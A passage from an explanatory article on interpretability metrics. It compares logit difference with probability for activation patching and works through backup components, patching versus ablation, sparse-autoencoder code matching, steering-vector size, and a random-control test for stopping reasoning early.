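The component looks eight times as important on the close pair. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the average is taken. The mean of the two recoveries is 1.1, which makes the component seem to explain all of the behaviour, whereas the mean effect divided by the mean denominator is 0.44, which makes it seem to explain less than half.

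Researchers have dealt with small denominators in several ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) leaves out the affected pairs, which on one task reduced 256 pairs to 229. This stabilises the average but tends to remove pairs with close scores. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) instead checks whether the right candidate still outranks the wrong one, which brings back the problem with flips. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest remedy, plotting one control experiment in plain logits because the percentages would have varied wildly.

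Large denominators also need care. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the denominator, which is the gap between the prompts, averaged 10 to 13 logits, so an effect of 1 logit would score about 0.1 or less. An effect of that size could still change the model's answer when the margin is small.

### Why researchers recommend the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits suit transformers because each component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. A component can therefore easily add 1 logit to an answer's lead, whatever the lead already is, but it can't easily add a fixed amount of probability. They note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is an even cruder measure because it doesn't change until the answer does.

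The choice of metric can change which part of a model looks important. Zhang and Nanda tested where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. They restored the clean outputs of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. Restoring them at the subject's last token had 4.33 times as much effect as restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

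Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the experiment with John and Mary, the corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. One head known to oppose the right answer lowered that probability by 0.022, which was too little for Zhang and Nanda's test to detect, but the test did detect the head when it used the logit difference. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally.

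### What the logit difference leaves unsolved

A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 logits in the clean run and trails by 5 in the corrupted run. A patch that wipes out all information about the city could make the two logits equal. That would count as a recovery of 0.5, even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

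The logit difference may not be the output margin either, because the researcher chooses which alternatives to compare against. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. It compared the logit of the originally chosen confidence level with the average logit of the other levels. If the original level scored 5 and the others 6, 1, 1 and 1, this difference would be +2.75 even though the model had switched to another level. The paper also reported how often the first word changed and how far the stated confidence moved, and all three measures pointed to the same positions in the text.

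A larger problem is that effects measured one at a time may not add up. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring layers together typically had a peak effect at least 20 per cent larger than the sum of the separate effects. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that adds 0.5 logits would still do so after an earlier head changes. Patching one head at a time generally can't show this, because changing the earlier head also changes what the later one computes.

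Their test runs the model four times, with neither head changed, only the earlier head changed, only the later head changed, and both changed. The later head's output is set directly in every run. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with neither head changed, 2.5 with only the later head changed, and 2 with only the earlier head changed. If the effects add, changing both should give 1.5, and any departure from 1.5 is an interaction.

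Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the S-Inhibition heads and the heads that copy the name to the output. In the median run, the interaction was 0.007 logits, or 2.6 per cent of the copying head's typical effect, although the largest single interaction in a run was typically 17 per cent. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. This is good evidence that the model adds the two outputs together almost exactly. But the test fixes the copying head's output, which excludes the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to influence it, so it doesn't show that ordinary patches on these heads have additive effects.

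Backup components are another source of error, because later components may take over part of a deleted component's work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, deleting a component that supplied 5 logits would lower the logit difference by only 1.5, so an answer with a margin of 2 would not change.

The backup is even harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component until researchers remove the components it backs up. Measuring in logits can't reveal the backup, because it has no effect in the intact model.

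The size of a deletion is also partly arbitrary. Researchers may set an activation to zero, to its average over a dataset or to its value on another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these as different doses of the same intervention, with sizes that depend on the data.

### Why patching a part can flip an answer when deleting it does not

Deleting a component only removes its support for the current answer, whereas patching replaces that support with a contribution toward the other answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) works out the consequences for a model that chooses between two answers by adding its components' contributions into a score. A positive score gives one answer and a negative score the other.

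Let $d$ be a component's contribution on the prompt that supplies the activation and $r$ its contribution on the prompt that receives it. If the receiving prompt has a negative score with margin $m$, then

- patching changes the score by $d - r$, so the answer flips if $d - r > m$;
- deleting changes the score by $-r$, so the answer flips if $-r > m$.

Khemais constructs an example in which every patch flips the answer but no single deletion does. In a version with three heads, each head contributes −0.5 on the receiving prompt and +1 on the supplying prompt. The rest of the model contributes +0.5 on both, so the receiving prompt's score is −1. Patching one head adds 1.5 and flips the answer. Deleting one head adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5, but deleting all three flips the answer.

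The disagreement appears only at some margins. If the rest of the model contributed more or less, the effects of patching and deleting would stay the same, but the flips would change:

| Margin on the receiving prompt | Patch one head (+1.5) | Delete one head (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Flips | Flips |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Flips | Does not flip |
| Above 1.5 | Does not flip | Does not flip |

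A researcher who used only close calls would conclude that both methods show the head is important, while one who used only clear cases would conclude that neither does.

Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that several components each carry enough information to change the answer. Redundancy explains why an answer can survive the loss of any one head, but the same disagreement can occur with a single head if the rest of the model contributes −0.5 on both prompts. Deletion fails to change the answer whenever enough support for that answer remains, whatever its source.

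In a small trained network, Khemais found the predicted pattern in one MLP. Patching its output flipped 85 per cent of answers, with a median recovery of 1.04, but deleting the relevant signal from its weights left 57 per cent of answers correct. Khemais reads a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but in the example with three heads, each patch recovers only a third of the gap (1.5 out of 4.5). When effects add, recovery exceeds 1 only if the rest of the model's contribution changes between the prompts in the opposite direction to the patched component's.

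The theory assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in real networks. Khemais measured the resulting error for 39 combinations of deleted components. The theory predicted the network's answers less often when this error was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

### Equal strength does not mean equal margins

A stronger intervention usually causes more flips, so some researchers compare interventions only at equal strength. Matching strength doesn't equalise the margins, so they still need to apply both interventions to the same prompts. Even then, the flip rates hold only for prompts with similar margins.

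#### Sparse-autoencoder codes

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a combination of a few features, and the list of their strengths is called a code. Different methods can produce different codes for the same activation, and therefore different patches. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patches built from two kinds of code had the same effect on a model's choice between "is" and "are".

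They matched the patches' strength either by giving them equal length or by giving them an equal effect on the model's full list of output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the two codes' effects on the margin differed by 0.181 logits on average after matching for length, and by 0.021 after matching for KL divergence.

The original code's patches flipped the answer on 175 inputs. The alternative code's patches lost 11 of those flips when matched for length and none when matched for KL divergence. An average difference of 0.18 logits matters mainly when the patch leaves the two answers nearly tied, so the number of lost flips depends on how many such inputs the test contains. Matching for KL divergence uses the same outputs that the test scores, which makes agreement easier to achieve. When Zhang and colleagues left the two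 answer words out of the KL calculation, the alternative code's patches lost 2 flips.

KL divergence would be a poor way to match perturbation strength across different prompts, because it depends on the margin. With two possible outputs, lowering the margin by 1 logit produces a divergence of 0.111 nats if the margin was 1, but only 0.005 if it was 5. Equal divergence would therefore mean a much larger perturbation on the prompt with the larger margin. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by matching the patches separately on each input.

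#### Steering vectors

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering works because it recreates the activation the model would naturally have when doing the task. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model examples of a task, such as translating words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They tried to restore the right answer on 64 such prompts per model.

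As a reference, they copied in the activations from correctly ordered examples at one layer and every later layer. This raised the right answer's margin over an alternative by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effects of the other interventions as shares of that gain. Its last row gives the range for four comparison directions: the natural change on the same prompt, the average of that change over other prompts, another task's steering vector, and a random vector.

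| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Four comparison directions, same length as the full steering vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length, almost all of the effect disappeared, so successful steering at these layers didn't recreate the natural activation. Direction also mattered among vectors of equal length, as it did when Hu and colleagues swapped the direction of a displacement without changing its length. In Llama only the task's steering vector worked, whereas in Qwen every comparison direction except the random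 one worked at least as well as the task's vector.

All the interventions on a model started from the same prompts, so starting margins can't explain the differences within a column. Comparing columns is riskier. Steering scores higher in Llama than in Qwen only because Llama's reference gain was smaller. It raised the margin by about 2.2 nats in Llama and 2.4 in Qwen.

#### Random interventions as a control

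Reasoning models often keep writing after they have stated an answer. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) uses a temporary intervention to decide when a model can stop. The stop margin is the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning minus the highest other logit, so it is negative while the most likely next token continues the reasoning.

Once the model has stated an answer, they switch off 256 internal units that earlier tests had linked to continued reasoning, and measure the stop margin. They repeat this with two random sets of units, matched for number and layer. In their test on maths problems, the model stops early only if two conditions hold:

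- The targeted set leaves the stop margin at least 6 logits higher than either random set does.
- Neither random set moves the stop margin by more than 0.75 logits from its original value.

The second condition excludes states in which almost any disturbance would move the margin. But matching the number of units doesn't ensure that the disturbances are equally strong, because the targeted units may have been more active than the random ones.

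The rule doesn't match states on their starting margins either, but it depends on the size of the shift and not on a flip. If the stop marker trails by 10 logits and the targeted set reduces this to 4, the state passes even though the model would still continue. A rule that required a flip would accept only states that were already closer to stopping. (If the marker already leads before any intervention, the model stops without the test.)

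On 512 attempts at maths problems, the test led to 86 early stops, all with correct answers, and the full procedure saved 2.6 per cent of the reasoning tokens. A stricter version for multiple-choice questions stopped early 190 times, and 71 of those answers were wrong. The difference between the targeted and random interventions had an AUROC of 0.502 for separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was almost uninformative.
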